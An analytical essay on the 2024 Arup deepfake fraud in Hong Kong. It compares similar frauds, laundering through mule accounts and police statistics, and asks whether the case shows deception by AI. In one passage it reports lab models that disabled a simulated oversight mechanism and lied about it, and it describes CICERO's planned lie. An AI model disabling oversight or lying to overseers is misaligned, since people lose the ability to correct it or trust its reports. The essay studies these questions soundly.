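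In January 2025 police announced a similar raid on two sites in Kowloon Bay. They arrested 31 people aged between 20 and 34 and said the syndicate had used face-swapping software in romance frauds for more than a year (RTHK, *31 arrested over investment 'scams'*, 2025). The case involved more suspects than the Hung Hom one, but losses were just over HK$34 million, less than a tenth of the Hung Hom total.

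These syndicates probably had more staff than the Arup fraudsters needed. A romance fraud takes weeks or months of conversation with each victim, and a profitable one needs many victims at once. The Arup fraudsters had to deceive only one office and took HK$200 million from it in about a week, so a handful of people might have been enough. They didn't need to be AI experts either. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime found more than ten suppliers selling deepfake software on Telegram to criminal groups in Southeast Asia, according to The Record.

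#### The Singapore case of March 2025

A fraud in Singapore fourteen months after the Arup theft followed a very similar plan. The police account is more detailed than anything published about Arup, partly because the victim raised the alarm quickly. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam*, someone posing as a multinational's chief financial officer contacted a finance director by WhatsApp on 24 March 2025. The sender invited him to a video conference about restructuring the company's regional business and told him to contact a partner at a law firm.

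The supposed lawyer then telephoned, stressed secrecy and had the finance director sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day the fraudsters told him that the meeting, planned for 26 March, would take place immediately. On the Zoom call he saw deepfakes of the company's chief executive and others. The call and further messages from the "lawyer" persuaded him to send more than US$499,000 to a local company's account on 26 March.

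The fraudsters sent about 99% of the money on from that account, a mule account, to Hong Kong. On 27 March they asked for another US$1.4 million. The finance director then realised he had been deceived and alerted his bank, HSBC, which notified the police. On 28 March, two days after the payment, Hong Kong police withheld all the money that had reached accounts there, and Singapore police seized the roughly US$5,000 left in the mule account.

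The false lawyer spoke to the victim by telephone before the meeting, gave him a reason to keep quiet and followed up afterwards, which the fake executives on the screen could not easily have done. In the Arup fraud, instant messages seem to have served part of this purpose. The fake signatures that Arup reported could have been used on a similar non-disclosure agreement, but nobody has said that the Arup employee received one.

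Singapore police announced no arrests with this account, so it doesn't prove that the lawyer was a person speaking in real time. It is better evidence of how quickly the fraudsters moved the money, which had left Singapore within two days. The police caught it because the victim realised what had happened one day after paying. At Arup, about a week passed between the last transfer and the employee's contact with headquarters, far longer than the Singapore fraudsters needed to move the money abroad.

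#### The US charges of November 2026

Prosecutors in New York have described how a group of this kind allegedly divided its work. On 5 November 2026 they unsealed an indictment of three men, which the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Police had arrested Jacob Soall and Sharon Hazan in Spain and Guy Sheetrit in the United Kingdom between June and September, and the United States was still seeking their extradition. No court has tested the allegations.

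The words "super intelligence" in the announcement don't mean that the men had unusually capable software. The department uses the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an order from President Trump, as Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) explained. (The US$129 million in the charges is about 190 million Australian dollars, the currency of that headline.)

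The alleged method resembles the Singapore fraud. An employee, often in accounting, received an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential transaction. AI software then imitated the chief executive's voice, and sometimes face, in a phone or video call, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. The supposed chief executive referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, who gave the payment instructions.

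Prosecutors say that Soall mainly impersonated lawyers from the UK and worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The script included language to discourage employees from discussing the deal with colleagues. If the allegation is true, a group with access to voice-cloning software still used a person with a script for the conversation that led directly to payment. In some of the cases, this happened more than a year after the Arup theft.

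The other two defendants are accused of laundering the proceeds. Hazan allegedly boasted that he had laundered money since 1994, including more than US$400 million in the last three years. He may have exaggerated to impress other criminals, but the second figure is about three times the total the group allegedly stole. If his claims are roughly right, most of that money came from other crimes, and he was laundering money long before deepfake software existed. A New York court convicted him of conspiracy to commit bank fraud in 2008.

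International Business Times UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud Using Fake CEOs* dated the alleged scheme from about July 2024 to at least February 2026, which means it began about six months after the Arup theft. Reports of the indictment do not list Arup's loss. The largest loss they list is about US$11.6 million, taken from a British financial technology company, which is less than half of what Arup lost in a week.

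The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies and failed with many of them. In October 2024 a deceived employee of a New York investment bank authorised a transfer of about US$2.8 million, but back-office staff reviewed the payment and stopped it before the money left. Given the number of targets, the thieves may not have picked Arup with any care. It may simply have been the one where an employee with enough authority believed them.

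These examples are biased towards frauds run by people, because police can arrest people but not software. A fraud that an AI system ran alone would remain unsolved, as the Arup theft may have. The cases do show that people were still doing the talking and the laundering in deepfake frauds well after January 2024, by which time the software had improved. The Arup theft came earlier, so it probably needed at least as many people.

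### How criminals obtain bank accounts in Hong Kong

The stolen money is the best evidence that people took part. Arup's payments went to five Hong Kong accounts, and each needed a holder. Banks check a customer's identity before opening an account, which gives investigators a name to start from. Criminals therefore want accounts in other people's names, and criminals in Hong Kong have got them in several ways.

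Some people sell their payment accounts. A 32-year-old chef admitted registering an electronic payment account and selling it through Facebook to a stranger for HK$3,800, according to The Standard's *Wang Fuk Court swindler jailed 11 months for laundering over $64,000*. Fraudsters used it to collect donations meant for a survivor of a fatal fire, along with other money. In less than a week, the account took in 46 deposits worth about HK$65,000, and 48 withdrawals left a balance of HK$6.83.

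Others hand over a bank account for a short time. In 2022 police investigated a syndicate that advertised quick cash on social media and put the people who answered in hotels. There, members collected the recruits' online banking passwords to operate the accounts from elsewhere, according to The Standard's *Woman jailed for 41 months over $8.4m money laundering scheme*. The syndicate used more than 30 accounts to collect HK$31 million from 56 frauds.

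Account holders may also not know that they are giving away control of their accounts. In October 2026 police described a group that placed fake advertisements for modelling jobs. The group told applicants that they had to close their digital wallets and register new ones with phone numbers it supplied in order to be paid. This gave the group control of the new wallets, and it moved more than HK$2 million through at least eight of them, according to The Standard's *HK university student couple among ten arrested in model job scam*.

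Launderers have to keep recruiting account holders, because an account becomes useless once the bank suspends it. The people who supply accounts take most of the visible risk. Money laundering carries up to 14 years in prison in Hong Kong, and since October 2023 courts have given 516 people longer sentences for renting, lending or selling accounts, according to The Standard's *Dummy account holder gets enhanced four-year jail term over $11.6m money laundering*. The 139 people police arrested in 2025 over links to fraud syndicates and mule accounts included domestic helpers, waiters and renovators, according to The Star's *Hong Kong police arrest 139 linked to fraud syndicates, ‘mule accounts’*.

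These cases also help explain how the Arup investigation could go months without an announced arrest, even though the money went to local banks. The police could presumably learn from the banks who held the five accounts. But someone who sold an account to a stranger online may be unable to identify the buyer, and a company's registered director may be another recruit. Investigators who traced the account holders would then find only people with minor roles in the fraud.

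#### The five accounts that received Arup's money

If the fraudsters spread the HK$200 million evenly, each of their five accounts took in about HK$40 million, far more than mule accounts usually handle. The syndicate with the hotel rooms averaged about HK$1 million an account. In the case that led to the four-year sentence, one victim's HK$29 million went through 19 accounts, averaging about HK$1.5 million each, although the defendant's own account handled HK$11.6 million.

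Transfers of HK$13 million from an engineering firm to a waiter's personal account would look strange to a bank, and possibly to the employee making them. An account in a company's name would attract less attention, especially if the payments were supposedly for a business deal. The Singapore fraudsters used a company account. In a US case, prosecutors allege that conspirators registered more than 1,000 fake businesses and opened bank accounts for them to receive money from business email compromise, according to the US tax agency (IRS, 2025). Hong Kong officials have not said whether companies or individuals held the accounts in the Arup case. If companies did, somebody also had to register or buy those companies.

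The money probably moved on from the five accounts. Launderers usually split a large sum among further accounts, convert it or send it abroad, so that a bank that freezes one account catches only part of the money. In a June 2026 Hong Kong case involving almost exactly the sum Arup lost, police arrested 69 people over the suspected laundering of about HK$200 million, according to Yu in *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud*. That money came from more than 170 victims, so it probably needed more receiving accounts than Arup's 15 transfers did, but the number of arrests gives some sense of how many people can be involved in moving such a sum.

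#### What software could have done with the money

Software could have done some of the laundering. Once a syndicate has an account's password, it can move the money online from anywhere, and an ordinary program could make the transfers. In August 2023, Hong Kong police broke up a syndicate that had allegedly used face-swaps to apply to online lenders under stolen identities. If a face-swap could pass a lender's identity check, it might also have passed the check at a bank that opened accounts remotely.

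That case is weak evidence that software could have replaced the account holders in the Arup theft. The loan applications involved HK$200,000 over about ten months, while the Arup fraudsters needed accounts that could receive an average of HK$40 million each. The loan group also had nine suspected members, including one officials called a mastermind, and used real people's identities. Syndicates have since continued to get accounts by paying or tricking strangers, who might talk to the police. They would have little reason to take that risk if software could reliably open usable accounts.

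Investigators can also identify the people involved when someone spends the proceeds. In the false modelling case, they traced some of the money to a massage parlour, a university cafeteria and a medical clinic, and identified the suspects from security camera footage.

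## How much the deepfake contributed to the theft

The fake video call was probably a contributory cause of the theft at Arup, meaning that it raised the fraudsters' chance of success. It was not a sufficient cause, because it could not have brought about the theft by itself. The evidence doesn't show whether it was a necessary cause, without which the theft would have failed. People who cite the case tend to merge these claims.

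A tool's "uplift" is the difference between what its users achieve with it and what they would have achieved without it. The deepfakes' uplift was HK$200 million if the employee would never have paid without the call, but zero, however convincing they looked, if emails and messages would have been enough.

### Why the call was not sufficient

The fraudsters only gave instructions in the meeting, and they still had to direct 15 transfers by instant message over the following days. The theft also depended on the employee's authority to approve such sums, on payment procedures that allowed the transfers before anyone spoke to the UK headquarters, and on five accounts that could receive the money.

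A fraud can fully convince an employee and still obtain no money, as allegedly happened at the New York investment bank whose back office stopped the payment. The deepfake was also only one part of that deception. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, prosecutors say the group first identified accounting employees who could approve large transfers, then sent them non-disclosure agreements through an electronic signature service, and only afterwards arranged a call with the imitation chief executive. The imitation chief executive referred the employees to supposed lawyers who used the names of real lawyers at international firms, so an employee who looked up those names would have found them.

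A fraud like this has several steps, and its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier ones worked. A tool that doubles the chance at one step therefore doubles the overall chance. But if a second approver always telephones the chief financial officer, the chance at that step is close to zero, and even a perfect deepfake at an earlier step makes almost no difference.

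### Whether the theft would have failed without the call

The best reason to think the call was decisive is that the employee reportedly had doubts before it. CNN reported on 4 February 2024, citing Hong Kong police, that the employee first suspected a phishing email because it mentioned a secret transaction, but dropped the suspicion after the video call, on which the other people looked and sounded like colleagues. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024), relying on CNN, repeats that the employee put the early suspicions aside. The Standard's account doesn't mention these suspicions, but CNN's attribution to the police gives the story some weight. Police presumably heard it from the employee, so it is a victim's recollection of why the fraud worked.

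If the employee remembered this correctly, the call got the fraudsters past the point where they were most likely to lose their victim. A simpler deception might have done the same. In October 2026 a petrochemical company in Singapore received an email, apparently from a business partner, asking it to pay into a new bank account in Cambodia. The company noticed a discrepancy in the payment documents, so the fraudsters sent a forged authorisation letter bearing the partner's signature and stamp, and the company paid US$12.8 million, according to The Independent Singapore's *Scammers use forged company letter to trick Singapore petrochemical firm*. The letter served the same purpose as the video call supposedly did at Arup, and neither that report nor the Singapore Police Force's *USD 12.8 Million Recovered From Business Email Compromise Scam* (2026) mentions a fake call.

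The Arup employee may also have accepted much of the story before the video call. People who are sure a message is fraudulent don't usually join a secret meeting at the sender's request. If the fraudsters had also deceived colleagues in the same office, as police told reporters, the employee may have had other reasons to believe the story.

However, Arup's employee was dealing with a larger and stranger request than a change of bank details. A cautious employee might have wanted more than the single confirmation a forged letter offers before sending HK$200 million, and the call showed several familiar colleagues who all seemed to accept the transaction. The call probably mattered at this step, but there is no way to tell whether this employee would have refused without it.

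### Frauds of similar size without AI

Criminals had stolen sums like this from companies well before they had deepfakes. The closest match is the theft from Ubiquiti Networks, a Californian maker of networking equipment, which discovered in June 2015 that it had lost US$46.7 million. In a filing quoted by Fortune (2015), the company blamed "employee impersonation and fraudulent requests from an outside entity" directed at its finance department. The money belonged to a Hong Kong subsidiary and went to accounts overseas.

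Ubiquiti soon recovered US$8.1 million and expected to recover another US$6.8 million that was subject to an injunction, according to SC Magazine's *Technology firm loses nearly $47 million in digital transfer fraud*. Even if it got both sums back, it would have lost almost US$32 million, more than the Arup thieves took, two years before the word "deepfake" came into use.

FACC, an Austrian manufacturer of aircraft parts, announced a similar loss of about €50 million in January 2016. News reports described emails in the chief executive's name asking for money for a supposed acquisition. The supervisory board dismissed the chief executive that May.

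Fraudsters had also impersonated people over video without AI. In 2015 and 2016, a group posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked wealthy people to fund secret government operations. DW reported that members wore dark suits and silicone masks of Le Drian and sat behind an official-looking desk during video calls. Three victims paid a total of about €55 million (US$62 million), according to The News International.

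In March 2020 a Paris court found that Gilbert Chikli and Anthony Lasarevitsch had masterminded the scheme, which both men denied. An appeal court upheld that finding, reduced Chikli's sentence from 11 years to 10 and left Lasarevitsch's at seven, according to Courthouse News. The fraudsters used the mask only some of the time, so its contribution is as hard to determine as that of the deepfakes in the Arup theft.

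The Singapore fraud of May 2026 involving the Strait of Hormuz had almost the same plot. Before joining the fake meeting, the victim received an email asking for urgent funding, with a letter of guarantee that appeared to carry the prime minister's signature. He lost at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million), according to CNA's *Man loses S$4.9 million in Strait of Hormuz funding assistance scam*. That is much less than Le Drian's impersonators took from an average victim.

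Two frauds can't show whether masks or deepfakes work better, because the victims, the sums requested and the skill of the criminals all differed. The comparison does suggest that software makes it easier to impersonate several people at once. A mask needs a maker and a performer of roughly the right build, and it produces one face. With deepfakes, the Singapore fraudsters could fill a meeting with fake officials, and the Arup fraudsters could fill one with imitations of finance staff the victim knew. The software may have made a convincing meeting easier to stage more than it made the theft possible.

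#### The false chairman on WhatsApp

A larger fraud than Arup's took place in Singapore in April 2026, apparently without a fake meeting. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026), the chief executive of a Singapore-based company received a WhatsApp call on 9 April from someone posing as the chairman of the firm's headquarters. The caller told him to take charge of an acquisition. The chief executive had his chief financial officer arrange the funding, and the company sent US$36.3 million to two local accounts between 13 and 17 April.

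The fraud came to light on 17 April, when the chief executive checked the acquisition with the real chairman. By then about US$26.5 million had already gone to Hong Kong. Police seized US$9.7 million in Singapore and more than US$11.1 million in Hong Kong bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, which leaves roughly US$15.5 million missing. They also arrested two Singaporeans who had helped to open a company account for the money. (The police breakdown of the payments, US$27.1 million from a Luxembourg subsidiary and US$9.7 million from the Singapore company, adds up to US$36.8 million, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong.)

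This case is weaker evidence than the Ubiquiti case about what fraudsters can do without AI, because nobody has ruled out a voice clone. The police account doesn't mention AI, say whether the call included video, or explain why the chief executive believed he was speaking to the chairman. The same police force was publicising the Hormuz deepfakes that month, so it would probably have mentioned a cloned voice if it had found one. But the police may not have had a recording of the call.

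The April fraud shows that a theft of this size doesn't require a group video call. The fake chairman persuaded the company's most senior executive in Singapore, who then gave his finance chief a genuine order, so there was no fake for the finance chief to detect.

In several of these frauds, the victim found out by contacting the person or company the fraudsters had impersonated. The Arup employee contacted headquarters, the Singapore chief executive asked his chairman, and the Hormuz victim contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet. If they had done so before paying, they would have lost nothing. The failure to check before paying was therefore more clearly necessary to the Arup theft than the deepfake was, and it was equally important in frauds with no deepfake.

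### The failed attempts that nobody hears about

The Arup theft became famous because it succeeded and the sum was very large. If the employee had contacted headquarters before the first transfer, the same deepfakes would have earned the fraudsters nothing, and the public would probably never have heard of the attempt. Companies that detect a fake have little to report and may not want to publicize that criminals are targeting them.

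Two failed attempts did become public in 2024. In May, The Guardian reported that fraudsters had targeted the advertising group WPP. They set up a WhatsApp account with a photograph of its chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of the group's agencies. In the meeting, they played YouTube footage of another senior executive with a cloned voice and impersonated Read in the chat window. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, hoping to obtain money and personal details. WPP said its staff's vigilance had prevented the fraud but did not say how they had recognized it.

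Police described much the same method in the Arup case. It failed at the other company, but at Arup the thieves used it to steal US$25 million. The difference could be due to the quality of the fakes, the plausibility of the request or the person who received it, and the published accounts lack the detail to show which.

The attempted fraud against the carmaker Ferrari failed for a clearer reason. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive then received a phone call from someone using a good imitation of Vigna's voice and southern Italian accent. He noticed that the intonation was slightly mechanical, and when he asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

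The Ferrari fake was more capable than Arup's in that the caller could hold a conversation. It failed because the executive asked a test question that the caller could not answer. The recorded figures on the Arup call could not have answered one either, but the employee had little chance to speak and nobody asked. The Ferrari call also shows that a fake can make a fraud less likely to succeed. The executive might have believed the written messages, but the caller's odd voice raised suspicion.

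Even the known failures are an unusual sample, because WPP and Ferrari are well-known companies and the question about the book makes a good story. Failed frauds without a deepfake get even less attention, although some reach the press. Chua (2026), in *‘Do it now’*, described how someone impersonated a company's chairman in a Microsoft Teams chat and nearly cost the company S$120,000. The same article reported that Singapore police had counted 262 cases of business email compromise in the first six months of 2026, up from 156 a year earlier.

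Selective reporting can make deepfake calls seem much more effective than they are. Suppose that criminals try a deepfake call at 1,000 companies and succeed at ten. If the press reports every success but only one failure in a hundred, the public will hear of ten successes and about ten failures, so the method will seem to work half the time when its true success rate is 1%. The real reporting rates are unknown, so the true success rate can't be calculated by counting news stories.

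### What Hong Kong's statistics count

Police records are a better place to look for a rate, because police count cases that never reach the news. In Hong Kong those records make deepfake fraud look very rare. Police had received three cases between the start of their separate count in 2023 and 31 May 2024, the Hong Kong Government told legislators:

| Date of case | Method | Sum involved |
|---|---|---|
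| August 2023 | A syndicate allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans | HK$200,000 |
| January 2024 | The recorded group video conference at Arup | About HK$200 million |
| May 2024 | Altered public video played to an employee of a trading company | Nearly HK$4 million |

Arup accounts for about 98% of the money in the three cases, which have little in common beyond the software. In the loan case, the fraudsters wanted to pass as other borrowers rather than as a manager. Police found them through their own intelligence work, and without that investigation the official count would have been two cases.

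The count was even lower two years later. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), police recorded 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026, none of them a deepfake-related scam. If the technology had made this kind of theft easy, one would expect more cases as the tools improved.

Arup's loss was unusually large for fraud in Hong Kong. Deception cost victims there about HK$9.2 billion in 2024 across roughly 44,500 cases, according to the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*, a police publication. Arup's HK$200 million was about 2% of that total and nearly a thousand times the average loss of about HK$207,000. An annual total for deepfake losses would therefore depend mostly on whether one theft like Arup's had happened that year, and would be a poor measure of how often criminals used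 deepfakes.

#### What the counts could miss

The police count can include a deepfake only if somebody recognises it. The romance-fraud syndicate arrested in Kowloon Bay in January 2025 had used face-swapping software for more than a year, so it was already using the software when the government reported only three cases. Its victims presumably thought they were talking to a real woman, and any who complained would have reported a romance or investment fraud.

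Classification could hide more deepfake cases. The government's 2026 table of technology crimes has categories for email scams, phishing and social media deception, but none for deepfakes, and the paper doesn't explain how police decide that a scam is deepfake-related. The table also leaves out telephone deception, of which police recorded 8,621 cases in 2025, according to the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre. A phone scam that used a cloned voice might therefore never be counted as a technology crime.

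Surveys of companies give a very different impression. In a survey by the consultancy Gartner, 41% of chief information security officers said their organisation had experienced at least one deepfake incident on an employee audio call in the past 12 months, and 36% reported one on a video call, according to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026).

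These figures are compatible with the police count because they come from a survey that wasn't limited to Hong Kong, and an "incident" need not involve a loss. They also depend on respondents recognising a deepfake, and a security officer may blame AI for a call made by a good mimic. The legislator who asked about deepfakes in June 2024 cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in such scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of that year. Police had one case from that quarter, but a company that screens online identity checks could easily count many rejected fakes that nobody would report to the police.

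Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, also believed that the official picture was incomplete. He told the World Economic Forum that his "understanding" was that this happened more often than many people realised. Other companies may have confided in him after the theft, but he gave no number, and it isn't clear which frauds he meant. He had just described people being deceived into making what they thought were genuine transactions, which also covers frauds that use only email. He called the Arup case "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said that people had always deceived others for gain.

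Under-reporting could therefore mean that deepfake frauds are many times more common than three cases in 17 months, but that wouldn't show that the deepfakes in those cases made much difference. Police had also found or received reports of 21 online deepfake clips of officials or celebrities by the end of May 2024, and the Hong Kong Government said that nobody had reported losing money as a direct result of them. Some victims may not have reported their losses, but people can also see a deepfake without losing money to it.

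### How much uplift one theft can show

Measuring how much a fake call contributes requires comparing employees who receive only messages with similar employees who also see the call. The Arup case involved one employee, who saw the call and paid. An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters that there was no group that received only messages.

Suppose that 60 in 100 employees like this one would pay after messages and a fake call, and 30 in 100 would pay after messages alone. The call would double the thieves' chance of success, but if it never deterred anyone who would otherwise have paid, 30 of the 60 thefts would have happened without it. There would then be a 50% chance that the call was needed for any one of them, including Arup's. If only 5 in 100 would have paid after messages alone, the call would have been needed for 55 of the 60 thefts. The Arup employee's reported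 doubt fits the second case better, but it doesn't rule out the first.

More cases would help only if someone had also counted the failed attempts. The American charges against Jacob Soall and two other men come closest to providing such a count, because prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of businesses and stole about US$129 million. Biometric Update listed six of the thefts, which totalled about US$32 million, an average of US$5.3 million. If the rest were of similar size, the group succeeded about 24 times. That would be roughly one company in a hundred if "thousands" means a little over 2,000. The number of successes could be several times higher, since prosecutors may have chosen the largest losses as examples.

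Even this rough rate doesn't measure how much AI helped the criminals. It includes companies that may have ignored the first email and never received a deepfake call, and prosecutors haven't described a comparable group that used email alone. A 1% success rate would make the criminals rich whether AI had doubled their chances or hardly changed them.

The Arup case supports the claim that by January 2024, fraudsters could use recorded deepfakes to stage a meeting that an employee accepted as real, even though the employee knew some of the people shown. The deepfakes probably helped substantially in overcoming the employee's doubts. The case doesn't show that they accounted for the whole HK$200 million loss, because other fraudsters had taken more from companies without deepfakes, and Arup's loss also depended on a week of payments that nobody checked in time.

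## Whether the case is evidence of deception by AI

The Arup theft was deception with AI, meaning that people used the output of AI software to deceive someone. In deception by AI, an AI system itself selects false statements or appearances because they serve its objective. A fraud can involve both. If a criminal told an AI agent to get money out of a company and left it to work out what to tell the staff, this would also be deception by AI, because the agent would have chosen the lies, even if the criminal had the idea and kept the money.

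In the official account of the Arup case, a person did all the deceiving. Tang's reply for the Hong Kong Government describes a fraudster doing everything from sending the invitation to giving the payment instructions, and mentions deepfake technology only as the means of making the video. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, similarly described deepfakes to the World Economic Forum as someone successfully pretending to be somebody else and using technology to do it.

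Neither man was discussing whether software could have goals of its own, and police have not publicly identified who wrote the messages. The two men's wording is therefore weak evidence that no AI system chose any of the falsehoods, though it does suggest that people close to the case saw no reason to suspect that one had.

### Four abilities that people call deception

"AI deception capability" can refer to at least four abilities: producing realistic media, holding a persuasive conversation, choosing to deceive to achieve a goal, and carrying out a deception autonomously.

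Researchers can measure how well AI produces realistic media, meaning video, imagery or speech that people take for genuine, by playing real and fake recordings to listeners and counting their mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, cites a study in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. It adds that fakes combining video, sound and text seem easier to detect than sound or text alone. The Arup meeting was therefore probably harder to fake convincingly than a phone call would have been, unless most of the picture was genuine footage.

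Persuasive conversation means changing what somebody believes or does by responding to them. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people's beliefs about trivia answers shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to AI systems and by 9 points after they talked to other people. The recorded figures on the Arup call could not respond to anything the employee said, so the call is not evidence of this ability. The instant messages are not evidence of it either, because their text and author are unknown.

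To choose to deceive in pursuit of an objective, an AI system must be able to produce both true and false statements, and must produce a false one because it helps achieve the objective. It does not need a face or a voice. In a laboratory example described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done.

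To carry out a deception autonomously, a system would have to keep a false story consistent over many steps, recover when something went wrong and obtain the benefit, without a person choosing, correcting or completing its steps. This depends at least as much on planning and persistence as on lying convincingly. A program could write an excellent fraudulent email and still lose track of which account it had told the victim to pay.

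A system can have some of the abilities used in deception without having the others. Face-swapping software can produce a convincing image of an executive without being able to form a plan, and a game-playing program can mislead an opponent using only text. The Arup fraud needed a convincing appearance, a choice of lies and two weeks of follow-through. On the evidence available, the software supplied the appearance, while people chose the lies and did most or all of the follow-through. Because the fraud combined all three, it is easy to credit the software with what people did.

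### Testing the Arup software against a definition

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing others to believe false things in order to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. The definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or desires. A system meets it if it regularly behaves in ways that tend to create false beliefs, and if pursuit of some outcome other than telling the truth explains that pattern. This makes it a fairer test for the Arup software than a definition based on intention, which anyone who doubts that software can intend things would reject at once.

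Their main example is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances to conquer territory. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO had planned the invasion before it made the promise to England, so a later change of plan can't explain the lie. Meta had tried to train the system to be honest, and no person chose the lie. The lie helped CICERO towards winning, which its training favoured.

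The Arup software meets only part of this definition. Its output helped create a false belief, because the employee thought that real colleagues were on the call. But the software showed no tendency towards falsehood. A voice-cloning program reads out whatever text its user supplies, and would have read out a genuine announcement by the chief financial officer in the same way. If the police account is right, the software also produced its output before the meeting began, so it could not have adjusted that output to what the employee believed.

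The requirement about outcomes is even harder to meet, because the software had no objective concerning the victim. The fraudsters wanted HK$200 million, whereas developers train a voice-cloning or lip-syncing program to produce output that resembles real speech or mouth movements. Nothing in such a program represents the person who will later watch the video, and it would have operated the same way if the employee had hung up.

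Someone could object that resemblance is an outcome other than truth. Park and colleagues include imitation among their examples of deception. Developers train language models to mimic human text, and the models then repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. If imitating text can count as deception, perhaps imitating a chief financial officer's voice should too. Developers have even trained some image generators against a second network, which is trained to distinguish their output from real pictures, so the generator improves by producing images that fool the second network.

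The comparison fails because a chatbot asked about knuckles supplies the false claim itself, while the user of a voice-cloning program supplies the claim and decides how to present the result. The same synthetic speech could be honest if the executive had approved it and its makers had labelled it as synthetic. It became a lie at Arup when people presented it as the chief financial officer speaking in a real meeting. The second network used to train an image generator doesn't change this, because it is part of the training program and can't be defrauded.

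"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" reaches the same conclusion about deepfakes in general. It says that neither deepfakes nor confabulations (false statements that a chatbot produces by mistake) in themselves "involve an AI systematically manipulating other agents". It treats deepfakes as a tool of malicious actors, separate from the learned deception that it surveys. The paper appeared in August 2023, five months before the theft, so this distinction was not a response to the Arup case.

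A later survey with almost the same title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception among animals. They generally look at how a signal changes the receiver's behaviour and whether the sender benefits. An anglerfish attracts prey with a lure that grows from its head, then eats what comes close. A fisherman's plastic lure also attracts fish, but the fisherman gets the meal, and nobody would call the plastic a deceiver. The Arup software was like the plastic lure because the people who used it got the benefit.

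*AI Deception* also claims that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when external conditions trigger it. Even if this is true of other systems, it doesn't apply to a program with no incentive to obtain a payment.

The verdict on the Arup fraud as a whole could change if new evidence showed, for example, that an AI agent had invented the secret transaction, or had answered the employee's messages and chosen its own excuses. If a chatbot had only drafted an email to a fraudster's instructions, the case would still be deception with AI, because the fraudster would have chosen the lie.

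### How much one theft should change a belief

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the starting probability (the "prior"), expressed as odds, by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 10 is fairly strong evidence, and a ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. The probabilities in the following examples are invented for illustration.

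Take the claim that recorded fakes can pass as colleagues in a suitably staged meeting. Suppose someone gave it a 30% chance before hearing of Arup, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that a theft like this had a 20% chance of occurring and becoming public by February 2024 if the claim was true, but only a 2% chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio is 20/2, or 10, and the calculation is:

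3/7 × 10 = 30/7, which is a probability of 30/37, or about 81%.

The remaining 2% allows for ways the reports of the HK$200 million theft could be misleading. The employee may have exaggerated how convincing the likenesses were to excuse the payments, or may have hardly looked at the screen. Most of the pictures may have been genuine footage.

The Arup theft is little evidence that an AI system can run such a fraud alone. People using recorded clips could have staged the meeting whether or not any AI system could do their work, so the theft was about as likely either way and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Somebody who gave the claim a 5% chance before the theft should still give it about 5% afterwards.

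The ratio may be slightly above 1, because an AI system that could run the whole fraud would also need convincing media. Evidence that the media works removes one possible reason for the larger claim to be false. Suppose a person was already 90% sure that recorded fakes could pass as colleagues. A ratio of 10 raises that to about 99%, an increase of a tenth. If the theft bears on the larger claim only through the media, the 5% also rises by a tenth, to about 5.5%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

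The effect is larger for someone who seriously doubted that the fakes could work. If that person began at 30%, as in the first example, the probability of the larger claim rises from 5% to about 13.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 3. The whole increase comes from learning that the fakes worked, and the case does nothing to settle the harder question of whether an AI system could do everything else. If the fakes worked, this person would put that chance at one in six both before the theft (5/30) and after it (13.5/81). The case should also change a 2026 reader's estimate less than a 2024 doubter's, because the 2026 reader has the listening experiments as well.

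The fraud appears to have involved human labour, which is slight evidence that AI systems could not run frauds alone in January 2024. If they could have, criminals might have used them to save themselves the work. The evidence is only slight because criminals with a cheap method that works have little reason to try a new one.

Repeated coverage can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The AI Incident Database's *Report 5540* page lists 30 news reports under its entry for the Arup theft. They describe one event, and much of the coverage comes from one police briefing. If a reader treated just two of these reports as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 10, the first example would end at about 98% instead of 81%.

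### Who cites such frauds, and for what claim

Governments requested the *International AI Safety Report* series, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, at a 2023 summit on AI safety. The series is a useful check on how experts use cases like Arup because it covers both fraud and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems, and treats them separately.

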